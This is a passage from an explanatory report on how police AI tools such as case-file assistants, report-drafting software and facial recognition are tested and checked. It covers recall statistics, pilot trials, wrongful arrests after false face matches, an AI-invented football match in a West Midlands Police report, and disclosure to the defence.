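A judge can ask whether STRmix has been tested on a mixture like the one in the case, as Catena did. If not, the laboratory can make similar mixtures and test it on them. Cybercheck had no tested range for even a careful operator to stay within. A detective could at best treat its output as an anonymous tip and look for independent evidence.

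Some agencies decided that Cybercheck's results were not worth buying even as tips. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation ended a $30,000 contract after it could not verify email leads it received in several cases, and Yakima County in Washington stopped using the software after many inaccurate results.

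## How AI case-file assistants can be tested

A police force can test an AI assistant by giving it a file whose contents somebody already knows, much as a laboratory can test DNA software on mixtures from known donors. But published trials of police assistants have mostly measured how long the work took and how the text read. They provide little evidence of how often the tools missed or invented something. The most rigorous trial, a randomised one in New Hampshire, found no significant time saving.

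### Why one good run proves little

To check Plainfield's forecasts, reporters mainly needed a list of predictions and a list of crimes. An assistant has no fixed list of outputs to check, because officers write their own questions. Calder and colleagues distinguish between whether a tool performs consistently on the same input and whether users give it consistent input. A test has to cover both, and a supplier's demonstration using questions the supplier chose covers neither.

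Testers also need to ask each question more than once, because a language model may answer it differently the next time. Calder and colleagues argue that a test of reliability therefore needs a statistical framework. Suppose two assistants each get 90 of 100 test questions right on a single run. The first gets the same 90 right every time. The second has a 10 percent chance of getting each question wrong on each run, so it will get about 59 questions right on all of five runs (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Detectives could learn to avoid the kinds of question the first assistant gets wrong, but a force that asks each test question only once can't tell the two assistants apart.

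Published benchmarks can only partly replace a force's own test. Calder and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found many were not valid measurements. They also warn that benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers. A good result also applies only to the version tested, and the supplier can replace that version.

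### Twenty messages among 47,000

Finding relevant messages is one of the easiest tasks to score. In a hypothetical case, a suspect's phone holds 47,000 messages, 20 of them relevant. The assistant finds 95 percent of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest.

- Expected misses: 20 × 0.05 = 1
- Chance of finding all 20: 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent
- Expected false alarms: 46,980 × 0.005 = about 235

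The detective gets about 254 messages to read, of which 19 are relevant, so precision is only 7.5 percent. This is still worthwhile because, at ten seconds a message, reading 254 takes about 42 minutes, while reading all 47,000 takes 130 hours.

Missed messages are the bigger problem. When a case file contains 20 relevant messages, an assistant with 95 percent recall will miss at least one nearly two-thirds of the time. It would need a recall of about 99.7 percent to have a 95 percent chance of finding all 20.

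This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they often aren't. If the suspects call a gun "the toaster", an assistant that doesn't recognise the nickname may miss every message about the gun. In the extreme, a tool that finds everything in 95 percent of cases and nothing in the rest also has an average recall of 95 percent. The test messages should therefore come from many cases.

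Running the search twice may help. If the assistant misses different messages at random each time, combining two runs raises recall to 99.75 percent and the chance of finding all 20 to 95 percent, but with about 470 false alarms. If it misses the same messages each time, the second run won't find them. A force can find out which is true only by repeating its tests.

A test also needs many messages known to be relevant. An assistant that misses 1 percent of relevant messages would still find all of 300 about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A perfect score on 300 messages therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, if there are no misses in n independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/n at that confidence level. Even a 1 percent miss rate would leave an 18 percent chance of missing at least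 one of the 20 relevant messages on the suspect's phone. Showing that recall is at least 99.75 percent would take about 1,200 known messages and no misses.

Checking a sample of the messages that the assistant didn't flag works badly when relevant messages are rare. A detective could read 1,000 of them and find nothing relevant, yet the phone might still hold up to about 140 relevant messages that the assistant missed. Better tests use closed cases that someone has read in full, or add known relevant messages to a copy of a real file.

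Detectives miss things too, especially after reading several thousand messages, so whether 95 percent is good depends on what percentage they would have found in the time available. None of the police trials described below measured this. To measure it, a force would have to give some of its own detectives the same file.

### Scoring transcripts and summaries

The usual scores for transcripts and translations can mislead. The standard measure for transcripts is

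word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a suspect says, "Um, yeah, I didn't hit him." Software that leaves out "um" and "yeah" gets two of the six words wrong, an error rate of 33 percent. Software that changes "didn't" to "did" turns the denial into a confession but gets only one word wrong, an error rate of 17 percent.

*Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where police, officials, academics and companies tried out four AI systems and discussed how to evaluate them. The paper recommends giving more weight to errors that could do more harm, and having experts read the errors as well as count them. The common automatic scores for translations and summaries mostly reward resemblance to a reference text, so a summary that swaps the attacker's name with the victim's may still score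 well.

Test material also has to be as messy as real police material. Participants said that shouting, whispering, regional accents, background noise and several people talking at once were likely to make transcription worse, so a test that used clean recordings would miss the errors these conditions cause.

Workshop participants agreed that human experts should be the benchmark for judging what matters in a case. One practical method is to have two detectives read the file of a closed case and separately list the facts that a colleague taking it over would need, including any that help the suspect. After the detectives agree on a single list, other officers can count how many of those facts appear in the assistant's summary and how many of the summary's statements the file doesn't support.

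The two original lists also show how much the detectives disagree about which facts are important. If each detective listed only 80 percent of the facts on the other's list, it makes little sense to demand 95 percent from the assistant. Invented facts need no such allowance, because detectives who disagree about what is important can still agree that something isn't in the file.

The format of the output affects how easy it is to check. For video, workshop participants strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, partly because readers draw inferences from a narrative. An evaluator can also check each bullet point against the recording at the time given.

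### Hertfordshire's witness statements

The most detailed British evaluation is *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025). It examines ADA, a tool that transcribes video interviews with victims of domestic abuse and drafts a witness statement in two to three minutes. The officer corrects the draft, and the witness must then approve and sign it.

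The evaluators had little to work with because the trial was paused. They compared 14 AI statements with eight written by officers, all drawn from test transcripts or closed cases rather than live prosecutions. They also interviewed three officers who had used the tool, along with managers, technical staff and the developer.

AI statements had fewer than half as many grammatical errors as officers' statements, but were harder to read. They averaged 53 for reading ease, compared with 63 for officers' statements, on a scale where plain English scores 60 to 70. Software that classifies writing styles labelled the AI statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers'. A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, but one officer noticed the word "insidious" in a draft although the witness hadn't used it.

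These measures don't show whether a statement is true. ADA's users kept a log of its errors, which is better evidence. Besides the baseless description of the woman's hair, the log includes a draft in which ADA gave a man "a known history of violence" that the witness had not mentioned. In another draft, ADA added that the weather was clear and nothing had blocked the witness's view. A careful officer would ask about details like these, so they are easy to overlook when they are invented.

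The evaluators reported that such inventions became less common, but the log lists examples without giving a rate. A sample of 14 statements would have been too small to establish that the problem had gone. Even if none of them had contained an invention, the rate across all of ADA's statements could still be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Evaluators need to go back to the recording, as two statements from the same interview show. An officer wrote that a man knocked the phone out of the witness's hand when she called for help. In ADA's version, he took the phone and disconnected the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird note that the difference matters, but they don't say which version was right.

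According to the force's figures, ADA appeared to add an average of 18.5 minutes of work per incident. The increase was 54 minutes for incidents that led to an investigation and 14 minutes for those that weren't crimes. Too few incidents involved ADA for firm conclusions, and officers may have spent part of the extra time on more careful interviews. Results also varied between users. An officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" saving, while another found that editing a disjointed draft of a complex case took longer than writing the statement from scratch. Results from a trial that recruits only enthusiasts, or only the best writers, could therefore be wrong for the force as a whole.

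At first, ADA picked up background noise, replaced swear words with asterisks and inserted random words, including the name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav. The developers corrected these problems quickly, but then traced some later errors to the corrections. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that version 1 had not proved the concept, and supported testing version 2. Version 2 may well be better, but a new test would be needed to show that.

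### Prototypes and a police exam

South Yorkshire Police built a prototype that is closer to a full case-file assistant. It uses freely available language models to summarise a case, build a timeline, compare the evidence with what prosecutors must prove and point out inconsistencies between interviews. The Police STAR Fund, which paid for the work, estimates that a more developed version might halve case-file preparation time. The fund's summary includes no sample size, error rate or comparison group for this estimate.

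The prototype reached level 4 on a nine-point technology readiness scale, which usually means that it works in a laboratory. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2024/2025 Police STAR Fund*, Derbyshire's police force has helped to test it, but validation in everyday use was still to come.

The same round of funding paid for a tool in Avon and Somerset that sorts low-level crimes into official categories, with a reported accuracy of over 96 percent. A police force can measure accuracy on this task, but the figure would be more informative alongside the number of crimes tested and how often trained staff agree on the category.

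The College of Policing planned a broader evaluation of AI investigation tools for January to April 2026. It would compare the tools' functions and costs in a small group of forces, study how those forces introduced the tools, and develop standard measures for later studies. Those measures should make future results easier to compare, but the plan doesn't mention measuring how often the tools are wrong.

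In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) put 75 questions to three commercial models. They wrote the questions from South Korean police manuals, covering subjects from domestic violence to traffic. A language model and police experts scored the answers out of five.

| Source of answers | Overall | Factual accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police manuals | 3.88 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
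| Gemini | 3.06 | 2.98 | 3.84 |
| Claude | 2.83 | 2.72 | 3.57 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 2.60 | 3.59 |

The models' answers were about as readable as the manuals but much less accurate. Some answers had no legal errors but left out a necessary procedure or a warning about unlawful arrest.

The comparison favours the manuals, though, because the models answered without them and the machine judge was given the manual's answer beside each one it scored. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better. The test is more useful for showing what a police chatbot might get wrong without the right documents than for measuring how well an assistant reads a case file.

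Lee and colleagues' results are also a reason not to leave the marking to another language model. They kept five scoring criteria on which the model's scores correlated with the experts'. Even on those, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A language model could help sort thousands of outputs, but experts still need to check the serious errors and a sample of the rest.

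### Report writing in New Hampshire

The strongest evidence on report-writing time comes from police in Manchester, New Hampshire. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested Draft One, software from the body-camera company Axon that drafts reports from the camera's audio. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual, then measured the time from opening each report to submitting it. The researchers had registered their method in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most interesting result.

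Across 755 reports, officers with the software took an average of 30 minutes less per report, with a standard error of 40 minutes. The estimate was this uncertain because a few reports took extremely long, perhaps because officers left them open while doing other work. In an analysis less sensitive to those reports, officers with the software were about 2 percent faster, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower. Among reports finished within four hours, officers with the software took two minutes longer, give or take eight.

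The trial therefore doesn't rule out a small saving, but its results are very hard to reconcile with the 82 percent that Axon advertised. That figure came from a testimonial by police in Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Officers' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring the time. In a survey after the New Hampshire trial, 48 percent of the officers who had used the software said it saved them time.

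Adams and colleagues suggest that writing the narrative may be too small a part of the job. Officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of property, and many already use templates. According to the EFF, Anchorage police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and the deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved. These trials don't rule out time savings on a task like searching jail calls, where most of the work is listening. The New Hampshire trial also tested software based on GPT-4, so a current product might write better drafts.

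Adams later co-wrote a study of the reports' quality. Ninety-two experienced supervisors rated 80 reports from the trial without being told which ones the software had helped to write, and they couldn't tell. They rated the AI-assisted reports about as good overall as the others but less accurate. The ACLU, which opposes the software on civil liberties grounds, says the difference would move a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile for accuracy.

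That result is cause for concern, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.038 in a study that tested six qualities, and the ratings measure only how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors. Counting the reports' errors against the body-camera recordings would be more convincing. The study also provides a rare human baseline, since supervisors approved only about 22 percent of reports in either group.

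Axon ran its own blinded study, in which 24 outside experts each reviewed ten reports. The study found better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness and objectivity. Buyers should give some weight to a blinded study even when the vendor runs it, but this one doesn't settle whether the reports were true.

### A test before purchase and after each update

No standard test for these assistants exists yet. The protocol below combines recommendations from Ogbonna and colleagues with lessons from the trials above. Its sample sizes are starting points that a force should adjust to the risk.

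1. Define the task and the pass marks before seeing any results. State whether the assistant will replace a detective's reading or search material that nobody would otherwise read, because the first use needs a much higher recall.

2. Build a test set from at least 30 closed cases, with 300 or more items known to be relevant. Include slang, misspellings, poor audio, photographs and every language that the force expects to rely on. Include evidence that helps the suspect, and at least 100 questions that the file can't answer, to see whether the assistant makes something up. Don't show the test set to the supplier.

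3. Give a share of the same material to detectives, with the time they would normally have. Their misses and mistakes are the baseline.

4. Have officers with different levels of experience write the questions. Run each question five times in each of three wordings, and report both the share of single answers that are right and the share of questions that the assistant gets right every time.

5. Score transcripts and translations against the recordings, using qualified translators. For summaries, use fact lists that detectives have agreed in advance, and hide which summaries came from the assistant. Include a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and someone from outside the police among the scorers.

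6. Sort errors by the harm they could do. Report missed alibis, invented descriptions and reversed denials separately, so that hundreds of correct but trivial details can't average them away.

7. Randomly assign comparable new cases to officers with and without the assistant, starting with simple offences such as shoplifting. Time the whole job, including checking and later corrections. Save every first draft, because some products don't. Draft One's draft disappears when the officer closes the window, according to the EFF.

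8. Approve the assistant only for the tasks and material it has passed on. Essex Police took this approach when testing Draft One, limiting it to officers' own material. The Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026) advise more testing before any extension to victims' and witnesses' statements.

A small force would struggle to do all this alone. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend shared collections of anonymised or synthetic test data, and suggest that outside experts design the tests while police run them on sensitive files. Forces that buy the same product could then divide the work, although each would still need to check how the product handles its local dialects and record systems.

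After a model update, the force should repeat steps 4 to 6 before officers use the new version, and compare the two versions item by item. Suppose the old version found 288 of the 300 known items and the new one finds 291. The total has risen by three, but the new version may have found all 12 items that the old one missed and missed nine that the old one found. Someone should review those nine. If they are all voice messages in one language, the force should keep the old version for that language or send the recordings to a translator.

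The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available during the test. Running about 50 fixed questions every week would help catch unannounced changes. The force should also add new items from recently closed cases each time, so that a model can't keep passing just because its developers tuned it to the old ones.

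## Whether officers check what the software tells them

Testing can lower a tool's error rate but never bring it to zero, so police forces also treat the software's output as only a lead and have a person decide what to do with it. This safeguard works only if the person checks the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, can undermine it.

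Face recognition provides the best record of whether officers check what software tells them, because someone jailed after a false match can often prove that they were somewhere else. American police are known to have wrongly arrested more than a dozen people after such matches, in some cases despite a rule that a match was only a lead. There is much less evidence about AI assistants, and it consists mostly of individual incidents.

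### From a blurry still to an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera filmed him from above, and a baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson had talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on behalf of Robert Williams, describes what the police did next. The complaint gives one side's allegations, and the city later settled without admitting liability.

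Detroit police did nothing with the case for five months. Then a detective sent in a still from the video for a face recognition search, which the Michigan State Police ran against a database that included driver's licence photographs. Three days later they sent back a report naming Williams.

The match was to Williams's expired licence. The state also had his current photograph, but the search had not returned it as a likely match, which was a reason to doubt the result. The report included no confidence score and none of the other candidates, and the detectives asked for neither. It did state in capital letters that the match was only a lead and "not probable cause to arrest".

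Donald Bussa, the detective who took over in May 2019, tried to show photographs to people who had been in the shop, but Shinola didn't want to make its employees appear in court. He turned to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had not been there and had only watched the video. Police told her that face recognition had found a suspect. While Bussa stood nearby, she compared six photographs with a video still she had brought with her and picked Williams.

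Bussa wrote the warrant request that day. He reported a face recognition "hit" and an identification from a line-up, but left out the poor quality of the still, the expired licence and the fact that Johnston had not witnessed the theft. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. A prosecutor and a magistrate also approved it, and Bussa gave neither of them the video.

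In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had asked where he was at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit. When officers finally showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it.

### Why the line-up was not a second opinion

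A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion against new evidence from a witness's memory. The software picked Williams because his photograph resembled the still, while detectives took the other five photographs from a collection they had saved, so he was likely to be the best match in the line-up whether or not he was guilty. If a fingerprint had led police to him instead, he would have had no particular reason to look like the thief. Johnston also had no memory of the thief to draw on, so she compared the still with a photograph of Williams, as the software had already done.

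Kovera (2023), an expert for Williams's side, describes in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* an experiment that helps show how much this matters. People looked at someone standing in front of them and tried to find that person among ten photographs. When the person's photograph was there, 66.9 percent picked it, but 37.8 percent still picked somebody when it wasn't.

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said the software used by itself would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. If so, a match starts with a 4 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 24. The table combines his rough estimate with the figures from the experiment.

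| Type of line-up | Suspect picked if guilty | Suspect picked if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices fall evenly on all ten people | 66.9% | 3.8% | 18 | 42% |
| Suspect is a lookalike who attracts every wrong choice | 66.9% | 37.8% | 1.8 | 7% |

Most real line-ups will fall between the two. Still, the identification of a lookalike may add almost no evidence of guilt, and even after a fair line-up this suspect would be more likely innocent than guilty.

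Witnesses are more likely to pick an innocent person from a line-up when the instructions hint that the culprit is in it. In one experiment, students watched a staged act of vandalism and then viewed a line-up that did not include the vandal. Of those whose instructions suggested he was there, 78 percent picked an innocent person, compared with 33 percent of those told he might not be. The groups were small, but an analysis of 22 studies with nearly 2,600 witnesses found a similar effect. In line-ups without the culprit, accuracy was 60 percent when witnesses were warned that he might be absent and 35 percent when they were not.

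The officer running the line-up can also give hints without meaning to. In an experiment by Greathouse and Kovera, the odds that an identification of the suspect was correct were twice as high when the person running the line-up didn't know who the suspect was. Yet people who knew the suspect's identity did not report putting more pressure on witnesses, and their witnesses did not report feeling more. An officer's honest assurance that nobody steered the witness is therefore weak evidence that nobody did.

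Kovera also sees the seven minutes Johnston took as a reason to doubt the identification, since accurate witnesses in several studies usually decided within 36 seconds. This is less convincing, because those studies tested memory and Johnston was comparing pictures.

Checking a face recognition match with an eyewitness doesn't solve the lookalike problem. Fitzgerald (2026), a psychologist, uses the case of Beau Burgess to explain how face recognition leads increase the risk of mistaken identification. Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Burgess in August 2025 after a false match and after an eyewitness then picked him from a set of photographs.

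### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city also accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the full agreement. Its main terms are:

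- Police may run searches only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. A theft like the one at Shinola no longer qualifies.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead.
- Police need independent, reliable evidence against a person before putting them in a photo line-up. A match and a line-up identification together are not enough for an arrest.
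- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
- The lead report must list defects in the original image, any editing, the date of the matching photograph and how many other photographs of that person are in the database. Detectives must attach it to any warrant request.
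- Two commanders must approve an arrest in writing.
- The department must audit cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face recognition lead, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The rule on independent evidence helps most with the line-up problem because it applies before the line-up as well as before the arrest. If police have good separate evidence against everyone they put in line-ups, fewer innocent people will be there to be misidentified. How well the rule works depends largely on what a supervisor accepts as independent. A suspect's height and build, for example, add little if they were already visible in the still.

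### More than a dozen known arrests

Williams's case was the first wrongful arrest of this kind to become public, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. By January 2025 the Washington Post knew of eight in the United States. In June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen, and the ACLU of Georgia also counts more than a dozen. These are only the cases that reporters and lawyers have found, so the true number is probably higher. They also don't show how often matches lead to wrongful arrests, which would require knowing how many led to correct ones. Face recognition does sometimes lead police to the right person, as in Fitzgerald's other example, where it helped convict a man of child abuse image offences.

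The Post's investigation found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by face recognition without other evidence, according to Fortune (2025). In most cases police had not gathered basic information such as alibis. Some had ignored DNA or fingerprints that pointed to someone else. In one of the eight wrongful arrests, officers overlooked their suspect's pregnancy, Biometric Update noted.

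Some officers also reported matches as facts. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said the software had identified a suspected thief "immediately and unquestionably", according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the Post article. A supervisor or prosecutor reading this has little reason to suspect that the match was the top candidate on a list.

Later cases are similar. Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for her arrest in Tennessee. Her lawsuit alleges that they treated a face match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same mistake in Florida.

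In another Florida case, a man named Dillon did give police an alibi. Officers arrested him in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. An alibi is one of the best ways to check a face match, but CBS News reports that a match was the key evidence police used to dismiss this one.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of using face recognition only for leads. But a detective there relied solely on a match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect, according to Osorio's lawsuit. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit go ahead in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on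 "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

### Automation bias or ordinary carelessness

Police also accept weak evidence from people, so automation bias may not explain all these arrests. Bussa might have been just as careless with an anonymous tip. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 79 percent of the first 200 convictions that DNA testing overturned in the United States, according to research that Kovera cites. She also cites a study suggesting that officers often overestimate the chance that a suspect is guilty when little evidence connects that person to the crime.

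Officers also ignore or reject what software tells them. In Los Angeles they mostly drove through the areas PredPol flagged without stopping, and detectives in Aurora, Colorado, checked Cybercheck's leads and found that they didn't hold up. One plausible explanation is that following a patrol forecast means extra work for no visible result, whereas a face match could solve a stalled case. If so, officers will be most inclined to trust AI assistants when short of time, which is also when forces most want to use the assistants.

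Wrongful arrests can't show how strong automation bias is, because they include only cases where officers went along with the software. An experiment would have to give officers the same case file with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none, and compare their decisions. It should also attribute some of the suggestions to a colleague, to see whether officers trust software more than they trust each other. The line-up studies come closest, but they tested how witnesses respond to hints from people, so they are only indirect evidence about how detectives respond to software.

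### The football match that police did not look up

The football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police was much easier to check than a facial recognition result. The force's report gave the date, 9 November 2023, and named the European competition, so any list of that season's results would have shown that Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham hadn't played each other.

The force bypassed the people whose job was to check such claims, even though the chair of Birmingham's safety advisory group had asked for "robust" information. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence structure. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report, although someone at the most senior level of the force approved it.

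The same lack of checking let through errors that Cooke did not attribute to AI. For example, the report stated that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam. The force's own records showed about 2,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 when describing a different match, in Paris.

Finding out where the invented match came from took more than two months. On 6 January 2026 Craig Guildford, the chief constable, repeated to MPs his denial that the force had used AI to prepare the report. He later offered them a "profound apology" for giving them incorrect evidence, The Spectator reported. There is no evidence that he knew his denials were false. He may have been unable to tell, because nothing in the report identified Copilot as the source.

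Cooke set out his findings on 14 January, after reviewing about 200 documents and conducting 20 interviews. The same day, Jacques (2026) reported in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that police had used false AI intelligence to justify the ban. That fairly describes the written report, but not the briefing that led to the original ban. Cooke also found that the ban rested partly on other concerns, such as the risk of widespread protests.

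Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report* says that Guildford stepped down. In March the force's suspension of officers' use of Copilot was still in place, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). A suspension prevents further errors from Copilot, but it wouldn't have caught the mistake about the 5,000 officers.

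### Two inquiries in Derbyshire

In October 2026 it emerged that the IOPC, the police complaints watchdog, was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* says the detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and allegedly entered sensitive case information into it. The investigation covers May 2025 to June 2026, and the IOPC has made no finding.

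Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. But drafting can be hard to tell apart from deciding. An officer might decide to release a suspect and ask Copilot only to improve the wording, or might ask it for reasons to release the suspect and then sign them. The decision is the officer's in the first case, but the final document may look exactly the same in both. A rule that a human must decide is therefore difficult to enforce unless the force keeps the prompts and drafts.

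Derbyshire's police are also conducting a criminal inquiry into an officer who allegedly used AI to create evidence in several cases. Press reports do not link the two inquiries. The force has removed the officer from frontline duties, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026), and the allegations could amount to perverting the course of justice. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reported that when the inquiry became public in June, police had made no arrests and prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected.

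If the criminal allegations are true, the officer caused the problem, so someone else would have had to check the evidence against its source. Alex Murray, who leads the police chiefs' AI centre, said the week before that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI because of doubts about its reliability. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

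### What an officer can and can't see in a draft

Human review catches some errors. In Utah, report-writing software picked up the soundtrack of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Somebody noticed the error before the report was submitted, according to TechSpot.

That error was very easy to catch. The clear weather invented in one of Hertfordshire's draft witness statements was much harder to spot. Reviewers tend to notice text that seems odd, but a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of its writing. Bad grammar and vague wording sometimes warn a supervisor that a tired officer has rushed a report, but an assistant removes those clues and may leave the errors in place.

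A long draft also contains many more claims than a face match does. Suppose a case summary makes 60 factual claims, three of them wrong, and each claim takes a minute to check against its source. Checking all 60 takes an hour, which may be more time than the assistant saved. A detective who checks ten at random has a 43 percent chance of finding at least one error and almost no chance of finding all three. After several summaries in which every checked claim was right, the detective may reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth the time.

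Even checking all 60 claims wouldn't reveal what the assistant had left out. Someone has to search the original file again to find omissions, preferably without using the assistant's summary as a guide.

Citations make the rest of the checking much easier, as they did for the investigators who dismissed Longeye's false confession. Detroit's detectives had a harder time judging their facial recognition match because the lead report included neither a score nor the other candidates. A citation is most useful when it leads to the original recording or document. If Copilot's claim about West Ham had linked to a fixture list, anyone who followed the link would have seen that the game wasn't listed.

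An assistant can also recreate the problem with Williams's line-up. Calder and colleagues' 15 police tasks include finding passages in witness statements that corroborate one another. If an assistant suggests that Dean committed a burglary and the detective asks it to find support for this, it will return the passages that fit Dean best, just as the face search returned the people who best fitted the still. In a file with hundreds of statements, some passages will probably fit Dean even if he is innocent. The detective would learn more by asking what evidence would clear him, and then looking for it.

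### Which kinds of review work

Warnings have the worst record. The document that named Williams carried a warning in capital letters, partly in red, and police arrested him anyway. Nobody knows how many arrests such warnings have prevented, so they may do some good. But Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that even officers who heed a warning can compound the error with the further steps they take. Wessler was one of Williams's lawyers, but the lookalike line-up supports his point. A useful warning would have to specify which kinds of evidence count as a check.

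There is also little evidence that approval by senior people is an effective safeguard. A sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the request to arrest Williams, and senior officers approved the West Midlands report. Another approval of the Williams request would probably have made no difference, because the people approving it read only Bussa's account and did not see the video. Having one person compare that account with the video and the lead report would have been a better safeguard than the three approvals.

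A second examiner, which Detroit now requires, can help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each examiner accepts 30 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 9 percent, but if the same lookalikes fool them both, the second examiner adds nothing. When two people compare the same pair of photographs, the rate will probably be somewhere in between. The second examiner should at least reach a conclusion before hearing the first one's.

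Blind line-ups and neutral instructions have the best experimental support. Police could apply the same principle to AI assistants by having a second officer answer a few important questions from the original material, such as who had access to a van, before seeing the assistant's answers. This is promising, but the line-up experiments don't show how well it would work on a case file.

A police force could measure how well its officers check drafts by planting one error in each of 50 drafts based on closed cases and counting how many the officers catch. The errors should include inventions, reversed meanings and omissions. If officers caught 40 of the 50, the true rate for errors like these would probably be between 67 and 89 percent. Giving half the officers drafts with citations and the other half drafts without them would show how much the citations help. The drafts should look like ordinary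 work, because officers who know they are being tested will check more carefully than usual. The force must keep all the test drafts out of live case files.

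## What the defence is allowed to see

When officers don't check the software's output, the job falls to the defence, which has the strongest reason to find a mistake. But defence lawyers can look for mistakes only if they know that police used the software and can get the records behind its output. American courts disagree about how much the defence may see. A proposed federal rule on AI evidence has stalled, and it would not cover tools that police use only to find leads.

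### Why a defendant may never find out

A police report usually describes the evidence an officer collected, and may leave out the software that led the officer to it. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police had used face recognition, and found that police seldom told defendants about it. Some reports said only that officers had identified the suspect through "investigative means".

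In an invented case, an AI assistant searches 400 hours of jail calls and flags one that mentions Dean's van. A detective listens to it, then finds a neighbour who saw the van near the burglary. The report accurately describes the call and the neighbour, but Dean's lawyer has no reason to ask whose vans the assistant flagged in other calls, or whether it missed a call that supports Dean's alibi.

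Disclosure is the prosecution's duty to give the defence relevant material, including material that may help the defence. Under the US Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. The duty extends to evidence that only the police hold. But in practice the prosecutor judges what is favourable, often without knowing how detectives found the suspect. A prosecutor may dismiss as irrelevant a list of nine other candidates from a face search, whom a defence lawyer may see as alternative suspects.

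Most defendants also plead guilty before anyone tests the evidence. In 2012 the Supreme Court reported that 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions came from guilty pleas. Ten years earlier, in *United States v. Ruiz*, it had ruled that prosecutors need not disclose material that undermines a witness's credibility before a defendant accepts a plea deal. Lower courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose evidence of innocence at that stage.

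### A secret formula at sentencing

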